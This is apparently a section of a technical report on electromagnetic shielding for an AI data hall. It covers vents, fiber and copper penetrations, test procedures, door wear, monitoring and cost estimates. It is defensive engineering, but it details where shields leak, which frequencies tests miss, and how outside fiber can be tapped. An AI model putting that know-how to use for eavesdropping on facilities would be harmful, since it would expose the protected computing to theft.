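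The current Unified Facilities Guide Specifications for electromagnetic pulse shielding limit the pressure drop across an air vent to 0.1 inch of water at an air speed of 1,000 feet per minute. The metric figure, 3.4 g/cm², is wrong and would allow 13 times the pressure drop. The 2007 template set a limit ten times stricter and gave the metric air speed as 305 meters per second instead of per minute, which is close to the speed of sound. Designers who copy these clauses should use the values in feet and inches and redo the metric conversions.

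ETS-Lindgren's typical figures slightly exceed the limit for TEMPEST rooms. NAVFAC also caps the pressure drop at 12 Pa for any speed below 7.6 m/s, and this honeycomb reaches 12 Pa at 5 m/s. The difference would hardly matter in practice, because even at 25 Pa, pushing 104 m³/s through a vent takes only 2.6 kW of airflow power, and the fresh-air vents would need a few watts. It makes more sense to specify the total drop at the hall's actual airflow and let the supplier size the vent.

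### Dust, damp and cleaning

Dust in the cells doesn't conduct, so it barely affects the shielding, but it blocks the air. An ordinary filter upstream can catch the dust, in a housing that staff can open without touching the honeycomb. Parker Chomerics' *STREAMSHIELD*, a catalog of shielded vents for equipment cabinets, lists foam filters with 30 pores per inch. A hall's fresh-air duct has room for finer filters and a pressure gauge that shows when they need changing. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require access doors in the ducts so that workers can reach the vents.

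Corrosion is a greater threat to the shielding because it attacks the joints. The fresh-air intake is the most exposed, since moisture from humid outdoor air can condense on cool metal there. ETS-Lindgren coats its honeycomb with tin and prefers brass to steel where humidity is high. But brass provides only 70 dB of shielding against magnetic fields at 20 kHz, compared with 120 dB for steel, and the current data sheet rates it only up to 1 GHz. According to the older sheet, brass and steel perform almost identically at microwave frequencies, but a buyer should get a measurement at 10 GHz.

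Brass in a steel wall can also make the steel corrode faster if moisture connects the two metals. Drying the air before it reaches the vent would reduce that risk and make tin-coated steel a reasonable choice. Cleaning the vent with a vacuum and a soft brush is safer than using a pressure washer or a hard tool, which could bend the thin walls or crack the solder.

### A tube for glass fiber

Fiber-optic cable can cross the shield in a narrow metal tube, but only if the part inside the tube contains no metal. Many cables contain steel armor, steel strength members, a metal moisture barrier or a copper wire that helps crews locate them underground. Any of these would carry radio signals through the tube. The templates forbid metal strength members in the tube, so installers have to strip them out well before the cable reaches the wall or, better, buy cable that uses aramid yarn or glass rods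 for strength.

The glass and plastic in a fiber cable lower the tube's cutoff frequency, as water does in a pipe, but much less. Silica glass has a relative permittivity of about 3.8 at radio frequencies, and most cable plastics have a lower one. A cautious designer can assume that a material with a permittivity of 4 fills the whole tube, which halves the calculated cutoff.

| Bore | Cutoff when empty | Cutoff when full | Length for 100 dB at 10 GHz, full |
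|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 35.1 GHz | 17.6 GHz | 19 mm |
| 6 mm | 29.3 GHz | 14.6 GHz | 26 mm |
| 7 mm | 25.1 GHz | 12.6 GHz | 36 mm |
| 8 mm | 22.0 GHz | 11.0 GHz | 61 mm |
| 9 mm | 19.5 GHz | 9.8 GHz | no length is enough |

A half-inch tube, the Navy's practical limit for an empty bore, could therefore let 10 GHz through when packed with fiber. A 6 mm bore is a better choice. At the templates' minimum length of five diameters, it is 30 mm long and provides 117 dB of attenuation. Extra length costs almost nothing, and a 50 mm tube provides 195 dB, enough to allow for hundreds of tubes side by side.

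An empty tube blocks radio waves better than one carrying fiber, but a wire pushed into it would let them through. Spare tubes should have metal caps, and guards should check them on their rounds. NAVFAC wants fiber, pipes and conductors to enter a TEMPEST room through one designated area, with only air intakes and exhausts elsewhere, which makes an unauthorized wire easier to spot.

### One cluster, or half of one

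The number of fibers depends mainly on whether the cluster fits inside one hall. If it does, the accelerators exchange results inside the shield, and only training data, users' requests, finished outputs and management traffic cross the wall. If a training run spans two halls, the accelerators must also exchange results between halls, and this traffic is far heavier.

Suppose each of the 75 racks holds 72 accelerators, for a total of 5,400, and each accelerator has one 800 Gb/s network link. A common type of link uses eight fibers, four in each direction. Suppose also that the self-contained cluster needs 32 such links to the outside. In the split cluster, assume every accelerator can reach the other hall at full speed.

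| | Self-contained cluster | Cluster split between halls |
|---|---|---|
| Links through the shield | 32 | 5,400 |
| Fibers, at eight per link | 256 | 43,200 |
| Fibers, at two per link | 64 | 10,800 |
| 6 mm tubes, at eight fibers per link | 2 | 300 |
| Capacity in each direction | 26 Tb/s | 4,300 Tb/s |

The two-fiber version sends several colors of light down each strand, which requires more expensive optics. Many operators would also provide less than full bandwidth between halls. At a quarter of full bandwidth, eight-fiber links would need 10,800 strands and 75 tubes.

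Even the largest of these fiber counts fits easily. At the table's limit of 144 fibers per tube, the bare strands fill only a quarter of the bore. With tubes 12 mm apart, 300 fit in a plate about 21 cm square. If all 300 leaked in phase, shielding would drop by 50 dB, but tubes 50 mm long would still provide 145 dB.

Installation is harder because the usual multi-fiber connectors are wider than 6 mm, so crews have to feed bare-ended cable through the tubes and join the fibers inside. Machines can fuse a ribbon of 12 fibers at once, but 43,200 fibers still require 3,600 ribbon joints, compared with 22 for the self-contained cluster.

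The shield also doesn't protect data once it leaves through the fibers. Someone who taps a fiber outside the wall gets the traffic itself, which is far more useful than a faint radio emission. The operator has to encrypt the traffic before it leaves the shield or guard the whole route. Either is much easier for 26 Tb/s than for 4,300 Tb/s, so a company should fit each cluster inside one shield if it can, or build one larger shield around both halls.

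### The copper that remains

The simplest way to keep alarm and control wiring from crossing the shield is to put the controller inside with the smoke detectors, leak sensors, valves and other devices connected to it. If the reference hall had 300 sensors and switches with two wires each, wiring them to a control room outside would take 600 filtered conductors. A controller inside could read all 300 and report over one pair of fibers. Card readers and ordinary locks can stay outside the shield, on the outer door of each vestibule.

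Some circuits will still have to cross the shield on copper, perhaps because a fire inspector insists on it or a device has no fiber version. Each conductor needs its own filter. Spare wires would need filters too, because an unused wire is as good an antenna as a live one, so it is better to remove them.

A control-line filter has to pass the wanted signal and block everything else, which works only if the wanted signal is slow. A 1-microfarad filter capacitor fed through 1,000 ohms takes about a millisecond to respond. That delay is harmless for a switch that closes when it detects water, but a bit on a 9,600 bit/s control line lasts only a tenth of a millisecond, so the filter would make the message unreadable. Faster building-control networks carry signals in the band above 14 kHz that the filter is supposed to block. No filter can separate a leaked signal from a wanted one at the same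 frequency, so these networks have to use fiber.

A filter's passband, the range of frequencies it lets through, should be as narrow as the device allows. NAVFAC leaves the passband for the designer to specify. Its clause on telephone and signal filters also gives the attenuation from 14 kHz to 10 GHz as 100 dB in one sentence and 60 dB in another, so the contract should state which applies. The reference hall should use 100 dB, to match the rest of the shield.

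Control lines that run outside the building also need surge arresters. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require arresters on alarm, door and control circuits to survive a single surge of 10,000 A, a fifth of the rating for arresters on low-voltage power lines. NAVFAC asks for spares equal to 10% of each type of filter and arrester, so even a hall with few control filters would need at least one spare of each type.

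Fire alarms need the most care, because a fault could kill people. A fire panel inside the shield can connect to the building's main panel over fiber if the panel and its optical converters have backup batteries and the local fire authority approves the equipment. Two fibers on separate routes would keep the alarm working if a worker cut one.

An emergency stop is a better candidate for filtered copper. With fiber, one dirty connector could stop a 10 MW training run if the hall shut down whenever the light failed, but if the hall kept running without the light, the button might not work in an emergency. A small monitoring current in a pair of copper wires can distinguish a pressed button from a broken wire, and the signal is slow enough to pass through a filter that blocks everything above a few hundred hertz.

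## Testing a finished shield and keeping it tight

A shield can lose most of its performance without anyone noticing, because the computers inside run just as well when it leaks. The Department of Defense's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (1998), the public text of MIL-STD-188-125, therefore requires tests during construction, at handover and once the equipment is running, then again at least every seven years. Operators of an AI hall could follow the same program, but they would have to test at much higher frequencies and allow for heavy traffic through the doors.

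### Tracing the seams during construction

Inspectors check the welds with a seam-leak test. An oscillator drives a current at about 100 kHz across the outside of the steel between diagonally opposite corners. Where the steel is intact, the skin effect keeps the current on the outer face. Where a weld has a crack or gap, the current detours around it and some of its magnetic field leaks inside. An inspector inside moves a hand-held probe, a small coil with a ferrite core, along the seam and watches for a jump in the reading.

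The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications call for a probe that can locate a leak to within 6 mm. Inspectors mark every spot where the reading changes by more than 10 dB, a welder grinds out and replaces the bad weld, and the inspectors retest it. A change of that size shows that one spot leaks more than the seam beside it, but not how many decibels of attenuation the shield provides.

A crack parallel to the current barely disturbs it. The template calls for connections at both pairs of diagonally opposite corners, and an inspector should trace each seam twice, once with each pair.

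If builders used the 5 × 10 foot sheets of the 1980 design, the reference hall would have about 1.8 km of seam. Testing at two meters a minute would take 15 hours for one pass and 30 for two. That is a small fraction of the thousands of hours of welding, so there is no good reason to test only a sample. Testing has to happen before concrete or wallboard covers the seams.

### Why a seam can pass at 100 kHz and leak at 10 GHz

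A 7.5 mm crack can be an efficient antenna at 10 GHz, but at 100 kHz the wavelength is 3 km, or 400,000 times the crack's length. The field that a small hole radiates far away grows with the square of the frequency, so the same hole's leakage can rise by as much as 200 dB between 100 kHz and 10 GHz.

The probe can still find such a crack because it picks up the magnetic field within a few centimeters of the steel, and that field hardly depends on frequency. But nobody can convert its reading into a shielding figure for 10 GHz.

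The test also misses faults outside the welds. A sound weld would pass even if it surrounded an air duct too wide to block 10 GHz or a filter with a bad capacitor.

### Antenna tests at handover

To find out how much the whole shield weakens a signal, engineers put a transmitting antenna on one side of the wall and a receiving antenna on the other. The usual method is IEEE 299, from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In Compliance Magazine's *The State of IEEE EMC Standards in 2025* calls it probably the most widely used of the institute's standards on electromagnetic compatibility. Military tests work on the same principle. With the distances in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications, a measurement at one point goes like this:

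1. Engineers set the two antennas facing each other with no wall between them, at the separation they will have during the test, and record the received signal as the reference.
2. They place one antenna 30 cm outside the wall and the other 30 cm inside, directly opposite.
3. They switch the transmitter off and check the weakest signal the receiver can detect.
4. They switch the transmitter on and record the signal that comes through.
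5. One of them takes the receiving antenna off its stand and moves it around, between 5 and 60 cm from the wall, to look for hot spots.
6. They turn the transmitting antenna by 90 degrees and repeat steps 4 and 5, because a slit leaks more in one orientation than in the other.

At the end of the day they repeat the reference reading to make sure that the equipment hasn't drifted.

The shielding effectiveness is the reference reading minus the reading through the wall. If the receiver shows −10 dBm (decibels relative to one milliwatt) in the open and −112 dBm through the wall, the shield provides 102 dB at that point. With a receiver that can't detect anything below −105 dBm, the same test could only show that the shield provides at least 95 dB. A reported result of "greater than 95 dB" may therefore reflect the limit of the receiver rather than that of the wall.

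The test frequencies matter as much as the test method. The 2007 template from the US Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) suggests testing magnetic fields at 14 kHz, 400 kHz and 10.1 MHz, electric fields at 200 kHz and 16 MHz, and plane waves (the kind that arrive from a distant transmitter) at 100 MHz, 415 MHz and either 1.29 or 18 GHz. The 2026 pulse template stops at 1 GHz, so the owner of an AI hall would have to add tests at higher frequencies.

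Testing at only a few fixed frequencies can also miss a leak. A slit leaks most when it is about half a wavelength long, which is 15 mm at 10 GHz and 37 mm at 4 GHz. Tests at only 1 and 10 GHz could therefore underestimate the leakage through a 37 mm slit. A slow scan across the whole frequency range at the doors, vents and filters would be a sensible addition.

Testing only up to 10 GHz may not be enough for future racks. An electrical link that carries 200 Gb/s at two bits per symbol has signal content up to about 50 GHz, and the reference hall's 4.8 mm honeycomb does not block signals above 36.6 GHz. It is uncertain whether an eavesdropper outside could use such signals, but the owner should measure a sample of points at frequencies up to 40 GHz before assuming that the signals stay inside.

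### Which editions are current

The 2006 edition of IEEE 299 expired at the end of 2022, according to the IEEE EMC Society's *EMC Standards Matrix* (2026), and a working group has until the end of 2029 to revise it. The lapse is administrative, because IEEE makes a standard inactive if nobody has revised it within ten years. A contract can still specify the 2006 method, as long as it names the edition.

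The revision of IEEE's *Standard Method for Measuring the Effectiveness of Electromagnetic Shielding Enclosures* (2025) covers 9 kHz to 40 GHz and makes the owner responsible for choosing the test frequencies and the pass mark. "Tested to IEEE 299" is therefore an incomplete requirement, because a contractor could meet it with a test that doesn't measure the shield at 10 GHz.

The current military standard is MIL-STD-188-125-1A, listed in GlobalSpec's catalog as *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based Facilities Performing Critical, Time-Urgent Missions* (2021). The listing is marked "CONT.DIST", which probably means controlled distribution. Some requirements may have changed since the public 1998 text, so a builder who has to comply should get the current edition through the government.

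### How many test points the hall has

The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications list where engineers should measure. The next table applies the list to the reference hall, using a 3 m grid on its surfaces. The hall has twelve power-filter cabinets, each 1.8 m tall, and sliding equipment doors 2.5 m wide and 3 m high.

| Location | Where to measure | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Corners of the room | Each one | 8 |
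| Edges between walls, floor and ceiling | Every 3 m | 64 |
| Joints between sheets | Every 3 m | 138 |
| Six doors | Corners, center, midpoints of long sides, handles | 50 |
| Twelve filter cabinets | Corners, center, midpoints of long sides | 84 |
| Two air vents | Corners and center | 10 |
| Pipes, conduits, drains and fiber plates | Each one | About 30 |
| **Total** | | **About 380** |

If the engineers measured every 3 m along each individual joint instead of on a grid, the total would roughly double.

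Suppose a crew takes one reading at each of three magnetic frequencies and four readings at each of five plane-wave frequencies. That makes 23 readings per point and about 8,700 in all. At two minutes a reading, one crew would need about seven weeks. The construction schedule also has to leave room for repairs and retests.

According to the template, transmitting during the tests requires authorization from the Federal Communications Commission or the military's spectrum managers, and military approval can take "a very long time". A company should therefore apply before it orders the steel.

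The template also has the engineers test the shield twice, once after the shield and its penetrations are complete but before finishes cover the steel, and again when the building is ready for use. The first test matters more for an AI hall because welders can still reach every leak and no racks are in the way.

The finished report shows where the shield is weakest. According to the template, such results may be classified on some projects, and an AI company should guard its report as closely as the building plans.

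### Floors on the ground and walls behind equipment

An antenna test requires access to both sides of the steel. If the hall's floor sits on a ground slab, nobody can put an antenna underneath, so a third of the shield cannot be measured directly. USACE accepts the seam-leak test for such floors instead. Builders lay insulated test wires under the floor before they place the steel, then trace the seams from above.

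Many designs protect a steel floor with 10 cm of concrete, which makes the steel harder to test and repair. USACE notes that the Air Force opposes this practice for that reason and requires a waiver for it. A raised floor might suit an AI hall with heavy racks better, since it would spread the load and leave the seams within reach.

A crawl space under the hall would allow a full test, but it would require a structural floor strong enough for the racks. This may not be worth the money, because an eavesdropper can't easily get under a slab either, and damp soil quickly weakens gigahertz signals. A usable signal is more likely to escape at the edges of the floor or through a pipe or conduit beneath it.

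Walls become hard to test once equipment stands against them. In the reference hall, the filter cabinets alone could cover much of one long wall. The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications recommend that large buildings keep the shield at least a meter inside the outer walls. A one-meter-wide corridor around the hall would add 104 m², or 17%, to the floor area. It would also let inspectors look for rust and unrecorded holes.

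### Current pulses and the working building

The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-188-125 adds a test that ordinary shielded rooms don't get, in which engineers inject a current pulse into each cable outside the shield and measure how much current gets through. For a commercial power line, the pulse is 2,500 A with a rise time of no more than 20 nanoseconds, and no more than 10 A may get through. A second pulse of 250 A lasts several milliseconds and must not damage the filter or its surge arrester.

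A reduction from 2,500 A to 10 A is a factor of 250, or only 48 dB, and the arrester provides much of that. A better test for eavesdropping is to put a weak signal on the cables inside the hall and look for it outside, from 14 kHz to 10 GHz, while the filters carry their normal load.

The pulse test can also destroy the filters. The 2026 template includes an instruction for designers to warn clients that, in limited testing, no combination of filter and arrester had survived the slower pulses, E2 and E3. The same warning appears in the 2007 template, so the evidence is at least 19 years old. EPCOS now sells filters as meeting the standard. A company that wants pulse protection should ask the manufacturer for a test report on the exact model, but a company concerned only with leaked signals can skip the pulse test.

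Once the building is operating, government engineers test it again by transmitting a steady radio signal at it from outside, measuring the field and cable currents inside, and watching whether the equipment keeps working. With the sponsor's approval, they can do a thorough antenna and seam survey instead.

An AI company could test the shield by placing sensitive receivers outside the hall and comparing the signals they pick up while the racks run a known workload with those they pick up while the racks are idle. Any difference is a leak from the racks themselves. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that the shield works, because a patient spy might have a better receiver or more time.

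### How a tight shield starts to leak

The military calls resistance to an electromagnetic pulse "hardness". It divides the work after handover into hardness maintenance (cleaning, adjusting and repairing) and hardness surveillance (inspecting and testing). The Department of Defense requires written procedures for both, and repeat tests must use the same pass mark as the originals.

**Doors** wear fastest. On hinged doors, dirt, grease and bent contact fingers all break the electrical contact. Doors that seal with compressed air have no fingers, but paint on their metal contact strips would ruin the seal, and the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require a label warning against painting them.

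Gaskets on filter cabinets and other covers degrade when electricians open the covers. The template limits the spacing between cover bolts to 75 mm. If someone leaves out one bolt, the gap becomes 150 mm, half a wavelength at 1 GHz, and the shielding there depends on how well the gasket still presses against the metal. The template has the manufacturer attach the nuts and bolts permanently to the cabinet so that nobody can lose them.

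**Corrosion** occurs where water collects or two different metals meet. Designers have to avoid pockets that hold condensation and leave access to check for roof leaks above the ceiling steel. In an AI hall, coolant pipes are another source of water, and a slow drip behind a rack could rust a floor seam for years before anyone noticed.

**Movement** of the building can strain welds and twist door frames. The template rejects a door design if the factory tests change the clearance around the door by more than 1.6 mm. Uneven settlement could easily twist a frame by that much, so inspectors should measure the clearances as well as check the fingers.

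**New holes** are the hardest leaks to find. A worker hanging a cable tray may drill through the steel without knowing it is a shield. Inspectors who trace the seams will miss the hole because it is in the middle of a sheet. In the antenna test, engineers move the receiver within 60 cm of each point on the 3 m grid, which covers only about an eighth of the surface. They also sweep the remaining surfaces, but at one frequency below 1 GHz, where a hole that small leaks very little.

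Preventing such holes is easier than finding them. The template forbids any penetration, including fasteners and mounting bolts, without written permission. Builders can make this rule easier to follow by welding rails and studs to the steel during construction, so later workers have somewhere to hang things. The military standard also calls for labels on every part the protection depends on.

### What is known about the rate of wear

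The clause that sets the seven-year limit cites no measurements of how fast shields deteriorate. USACE recommends bolted shields only for service lives of ten years or less, or for rooms that must be movable, but its template doesn't include the repeat surveys that would show how quickly attenuation falls.

The template requires a properly maintained door to last at least 15 years and 100,000 openings without dropping below the attenuation required of the whole shield. A new door must exceed that attenuation by 10 or 20 dB, which leaves a margin for wear. The 2026 template keeps a factory test of 100,000 openings, with shielding measured before and after, but sets no minimum years of service.

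A factory test can't reproduce grit, carelessly pushed trolleys or missed cleanings. The 1980 upkeep budget assumed new main-entrance doors every five years, and at the STRATCOM headquarters the filters failed before the building opened. Seven years between full tests therefore looks too long for parts that move or carry heavy current, such as doors and filters, even if it is reasonable for welded seams.

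An operator can collect better evidence by testing its own doors regularly. Suppose a new door provides 112 dB of shielding at 10 GHz and loses 3 dB every six months. It will fall to 100 dB after two years, so the operator can replace the fingers before then. This works only if the engineers measure at the same points with the same antennas each time and keep the original readings.

### Checking the shield while the hall runs

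The Department of Defense requires built-in equipment that can detect significant changes in the shield. This equipment can be a large permanent wire loop that creates a magnetic field, or permanent connections for the seam-leak current.

The Unified Facilities Guide Specifications allow up to 20 m between connections and 400 m² per test area. The reference hall would need twelve connections, one at each corner of the room and one halfway along each 30 m edge. The wires stay outside the shield and end in a locked cabinet, so they add no penetrations. An inspector can connect the oscillator at the cabinet and trace the accessible seams inside the room without moving a rack.

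Many server power supplies switch near 100 kHz and could mask a weak leak. The operator should take readings before and after the racks start running to see how much sensitivity is left. Fixed probes beside the doors and filters could take a reading every night and raise an alarm if it changed.

Like the original seam-leak test, this system works only at about 100 kHz, so it can miss leaks at gigahertz frequencies. A monitor for those leaks would need a small transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other. The transmitter would work best inside, because the receiver would then be away from the racks' noise. But the SL5 draft requires all equipment in the hall to use wired connections, and an intruder could use a permanent transmitter there to send data out.

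A one-milliwatt tone at 5 GHz, transmitted from outside the hall to a receiver inside, would lose about 56 dB over three meters and another 100 dB in the shield. It would arrive at −156 dBm and probably be lost in the racks' noise. If a door's attenuation dropped to 60 dB, the tone would be about 40 dB stronger and might stand out. A monitor of this kind could detect a badly damaged door within minutes, but it couldn't confirm that the shield still provides 100 dB.

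The template also provides for test panels, steel plates welded into the shield with connectors and narrow tubes for test equipment. Engineers can run a fiber through a panel from an antenna inside to an instrument outside without holding a door open. Each panel can leak, so its connectors need metal caps and it has to pass the same tests as the rest of the shield.

### Doors for a hall that replaces its racks

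The default opening for a shielded door in the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications is 0.915 m wide and 2.135 m high. The reference hall's racks are 2.2 m high and wouldn't fit through it. A door 2.5 m wide and 3 m high would leave room for a trolley, packaging and a larger generation of racks. The larger door would need about 11 m of seal instead of 6 m, but enlarging a small door later would mean cutting the shield.

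The preferred main staff entrance in the military standard is a long metal corridor that acts as a waveguide below cutoff. The corridor has to be at least five times as long as the diagonal of its cross-section, or 11.6 m for the default door size. A corridor 2.1 m high has a cutoff of about 70 MHz, so it does not block gigahertz signals. An AI hall should use the standard's other option, a shielded vestibule with a door at each end.

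The standard also recommends placing the two doors at right angles. A technician can turn the corner easily, but a 1.2 m deep rack on a trolley needs a larger vestibule. For the equipment entrance, it would be simpler to put the doors in line and make the vestibule deep enough for a rack and the people moving it.

Moving racks causes little door wear. If the operator replaces all 75 racks every four years, the equipment doors open about 150 times for the racks each time, or a few hundred times including tools and packaging. Moving the racks one at a time, at 20 minutes a passage, would take about 50 hours. Damage to the threshold is a greater risk. The template calls for portable ramps that can bear 907 kg on an area about the size of a wheel's contact patch. A 1.5-tonne rack that rocked onto two of its four wheels would put 750 kg on each, which is below the ramps' rated load.

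People wear out the doors much faster. Suppose 20 technicians each make two round trips a day through the staff vestibule, one at a time. Each door then opens 80 times a day and reaches 100,000 openings in less than three and a half years. To last 15 years, it could open only about 18 times a day. The operator would have to reduce visits or replace door parts every few years. Remote monitoring, storing tools inside and saving up repairs for one daily visit would all reduce the number of trips.

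The operator should schedule door cleaning and tests by the number of openings, using the counter that USACE calls for on each door. A calendar schedule suits a quiet command building better than a compute hall. The emergency exit needs regular tests even if it opens only during drills, because its contacts can corrode.

Electric interlocks prevent the two vestibule doors from being open at the same time. They release in a power failure so nobody is trapped, and staff can override them in an emergency. The template also requires an alarm when both doors are open, but the alarm only has to reach 45 dBA at 3 m, which is quieter than normal conversation. Staff would not hear that over the fans in a data hall, so the alarm should also alert the guards.

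### Work that calls for a retest

The Department of Defense requires a new acceptance test of the affected area whenever someone adds a penetration or repairs a breach in the shield. It also requires a retest after major changes to the protection. The next table extends those rules to the work an AI hall is likely to need.

| Work | Test before the shield is back in service |
|---|---|
| Replacing racks through the vestibule | Inspect the thresholds daily; antenna test of the equipment doors when the move is over |
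| Replacing a door's fingers or seal | Antenna test of that door |
| Replacing a power filter | Leak test of the joint, then an antenna test around the cabinet |
| Adding a pipe, fiber tube or cable | Acceptance test of the surrounding area |
| Welding to the steel or repairing a drilled hole | Seam-leak and antenna tests at that spot |
| Installing racks that use higher frequencies | Antenna test of a sample of points up to the new frequency |

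Most of this work can go ahead while the racks run, as long as the shield stays closed. But when workers cut a hole for a new pipe, the hall leaks from the first cut until the new weld passes its test. The operator can stop the sensitive work for those days, or build a temporary shielded box around the spot and test it before anyone starts cutting. Builders can avoid the problem for foreseeable changes by welding in and capping spare pipe sleeves and fiber tubes during construction.

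## What it would cost to shield the ten-megawatt hall

Shielding the reference hall would probably add between $5 million and $19 million to the price of the building, or roughly 2 to 6% of the price of the computers inside. The range is wide because manufacturers don't publish prices for the large filters, doors and pipe inserts the hall needs. If the racks were already bought and waiting, a delay of just over three weeks would cost as much as the cheapest version of the shield.

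### Where the prices come from

Public contract awards are little help in estimating the cost. BidPulsar, a website that republishes US government notices, lists a $401,040 Navy award from September 2025 for a shielded chamber. CanadaBuys' *EMC Shielded Test Enclosure* records a Canadian government contract worth C$1.3 million. Neither notice gives the room's size, so neither yields a price per square meter.

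The US Defense Department's June pricing guide, DoD (2026), averages at least three recent contract awards for each type of building, but there are no public awards for shielded AI halls. The guide does give percentages for planning and design (9%) and for surprises during construction (5%). DoD's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) adds a design contingency for items that can't be priced yet, ranging from 5% for a repeat of a standard building to 30% for a unique design with extremely complex or innovative technology. The low estimate below uses 20%, the figure for highly complex technology, and the high estimate uses 30%.

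In the next table, a "price" is a published price for the item itself. An "estimate" adapts a published figure for something similar. An "assumption" is a guess that a supplier's quotation should replace.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welded shell, 1,800 m² | $1,800,000 | $4,500,000 | Low: estimate; high: assumption |
| Inspection corridor, 104 m² | – | $560,000 | Price, for average commercial space |
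| Six shielded doors | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | Assumption |
| Power filters, 12 or 22 sets | $600,000 | $3,300,000 | Assumption |
| Arresters, switches and grounding in the entry vault | $300,000 | $1,200,000 | Assumption |
| Coolant, sprinkler and drain penetrations | $250,000 | $1,000,000 | Assumption |
| Two fresh-air vents | $20,000 | $60,000 | Assumption |
| Fiber tubes | $10,000 | $60,000 | Assumption |
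| Alarm and control circuits | $70,000 | $250,000 | Assumption |
| Inspection and acceptance tests | $300,000 | $1,000,000 | Estimated hours, assumed pay rates |
| **Subtotal** | **$3,650,000** | **$12,930,000** | |
| Design contingency, 20% or 30% | $730,000 | $3,880,000 | DoD percentage |
| Construction contingency, 5% | $220,000 | $840,000 | DoD percentage |
| Planning and design, 9% | $410,000 | $1,590,000 | DoD percentage |
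| **Total** | **$5,010,000** | **$19,240,000** | |

The low figure for the shell is $1,000 per square meter, close to the 1980 command building's rate in today's money. That rate already includes some doors and pipes, so the low estimate counts them twice. The high figure, $2,500 per square meter, allows for scarce welders, insulation between the shield and the building, and repairs to seams that fail at 10 GHz.

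**Doors.** The replacement doors in the 1980 study would cost about $11,000 (hinged) and $32,000 (sliding) today, but they only had to block signals up to 100 MHz. The low estimate is $25,000 for each of the four staff and exit doors and $100,000 for each of the two equipment doors. The high estimate is $75,000 and $350,000 per door, respectively.

**Filters** cost $50,000 per set in the low estimate and $150,000 in the high one. The low estimate includes eleven working sets and a spare, and the high one includes two sets for each group of racks.

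Most of the cost of the shield's penetrations comes from two bundles of half-inch coolant tubes, at $75,000 to $300,000 each. The vents and fiber tubes cost so little that even a tenfold error in their low estimates would add less than $400,000 to the total.

**Tests.** Two full rounds of antenna tests take about 580 hours, which would cost about $170,000 with two engineers at $150 an hour each, or about $440,000 with three at $250. The rest of each estimate covers weld inspection, retests and the shielding specialist that the Unified Facilities Guide Specifications require. The high estimate also includes a practice cube.

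The totals exclude soundproofing, guards, and the batteries that would hide changes in the hall's power use. They also exclude the shielded racks that the SL5 draft calls for inside the room, and cooling equipment that the hall would need anyway, which counts as a building cost. The estimate assumes an average US location and 2026 prices, so a builder in an expensive city, or one starting in 2028, should add to it.

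### High per square foot, low as a share of the whole

Building a data center in the United States or Canada costs $8.9 million to $23.3 million per megawatt without the chips, according to Cushman & Wakefield's August 2026 cost guide, as reported in CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*. A 10 MW building would therefore cost $89 million to $233 million. The true range for AI halls may be wider. *Data centre construction cost trends*, by the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend, notes that extensive worldwide figures for AI data centers don't exist yet.

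*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the AI safety institute MIRI, assumes that a current Nvidia rack costs $4 million. At that price, the hall's 75 racks cost $300 million. That may be slightly high. The research group Epoch AI puts the total yearly cost of an AI data center at $8.5 million per megawatt, including the purchase of the computers spread over their working life. Subtracting the cost of the building and electricity implies a price of roughly $3.2 million to $3.8 million per rack.

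| Measure | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Per square foot of floor | $776 | $2,979 |
| Per square foot of shield | $259 | $993 |
| Per megawatt | $0.5 million | $1.9 million |
| Share of the building's price | 2–6% | 8–22% |
| Share of the computers' price | 1.7% | 6.4% |
| Share of both together | About 1% | 4–5% |

RSMeans, a publisher of construction prices, puts the average cost of new commercial buildings in the United States at about $500 per square foot. The shield alone costs between one and a half and six times as much per square foot of floor.

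Even a hardened military building costs no more than that. *Sentinel & B-21 Program Update* (Temeyer, 2026) describes a missile command center with pulse protection and SCIF space that the Army Corps of Engineers is building at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. It costs about $120 million for 70,000 square feet, or $1,700 per square foot. That price covers the entire building, while at the high estimate an AI company would pay considerably more per square foot for the shield alone.

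The shares of the total are low because the hall holds $46,000 of computers per square foot of floor, far more than an office does.

The best cost measure depends on the decision. A builder comparing two welding bids should use the price per square foot of shield, excluding doors and filters. For a company choosing how many racks to put in a hall, the cost per megawatt is more useful, because the steel costs the same however much power the hall draws. If the reference hall drew only 5 MW, the low estimate would fall from $5.0 million to about $4.2 million, but the cost per megawatt would rise from $0.5 million to more than $0.8 million.

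Shielding adds 22% to the price of the building, which could easily be enough to get the project cancelled by whoever manages the construction budget, who may have no say over the money for chips. But the shield costs only 1 to 5% as much as everything it protects, and that is the right figure for deciding whether it is worth having at all.

A US government estimate gives the same range. The National Coordinating Center for Communications' *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) puts even the most expensive protection, at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz, at 1 to 5% of the cost of a new system if designers plan it from the start. The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because the guidelines cover everything from radio stations to power plant controls, and few of those have as much money's worth of equipment in a room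 as an AI hall does.

### Yearly upkeep

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff for inspection and cleaning | $75,000 | $300,000 | Half a post or two posts at $150,000; assumption |
| Door replacement | $30,000 | $100,000 | Door life from the specifications, assumed prices |
| Antenna retests | $60,000 | $310,000 | Estimated hours, assumed pay rates |
| Filter replacement after 15 years | $40,000 | $220,000 | Specified life, assumed prices |
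| Electricity lost in filters | $4,000 | $13,000 | Estimate |
| Computing lost during repairs | $10,000 | $430,000 | Estimate |
| **Total** | **$219,000** | **$1,373,000** | |

The two staff doors make up a little under half of the door spending in both estimates, because they wear out in less than three and a half years, while the other four should last 15. The low estimate for retests covers a full survey every seven years and a yearly check of the doors, filters and vents. The high estimate covers a full survey every three years and two checks a year.

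The electricity cost is based on Epoch AI's 2024 average industrial price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. Prices have probably changed since then, but even at double that price, the electricity lost in the filters would cost less than $30,000 a year.

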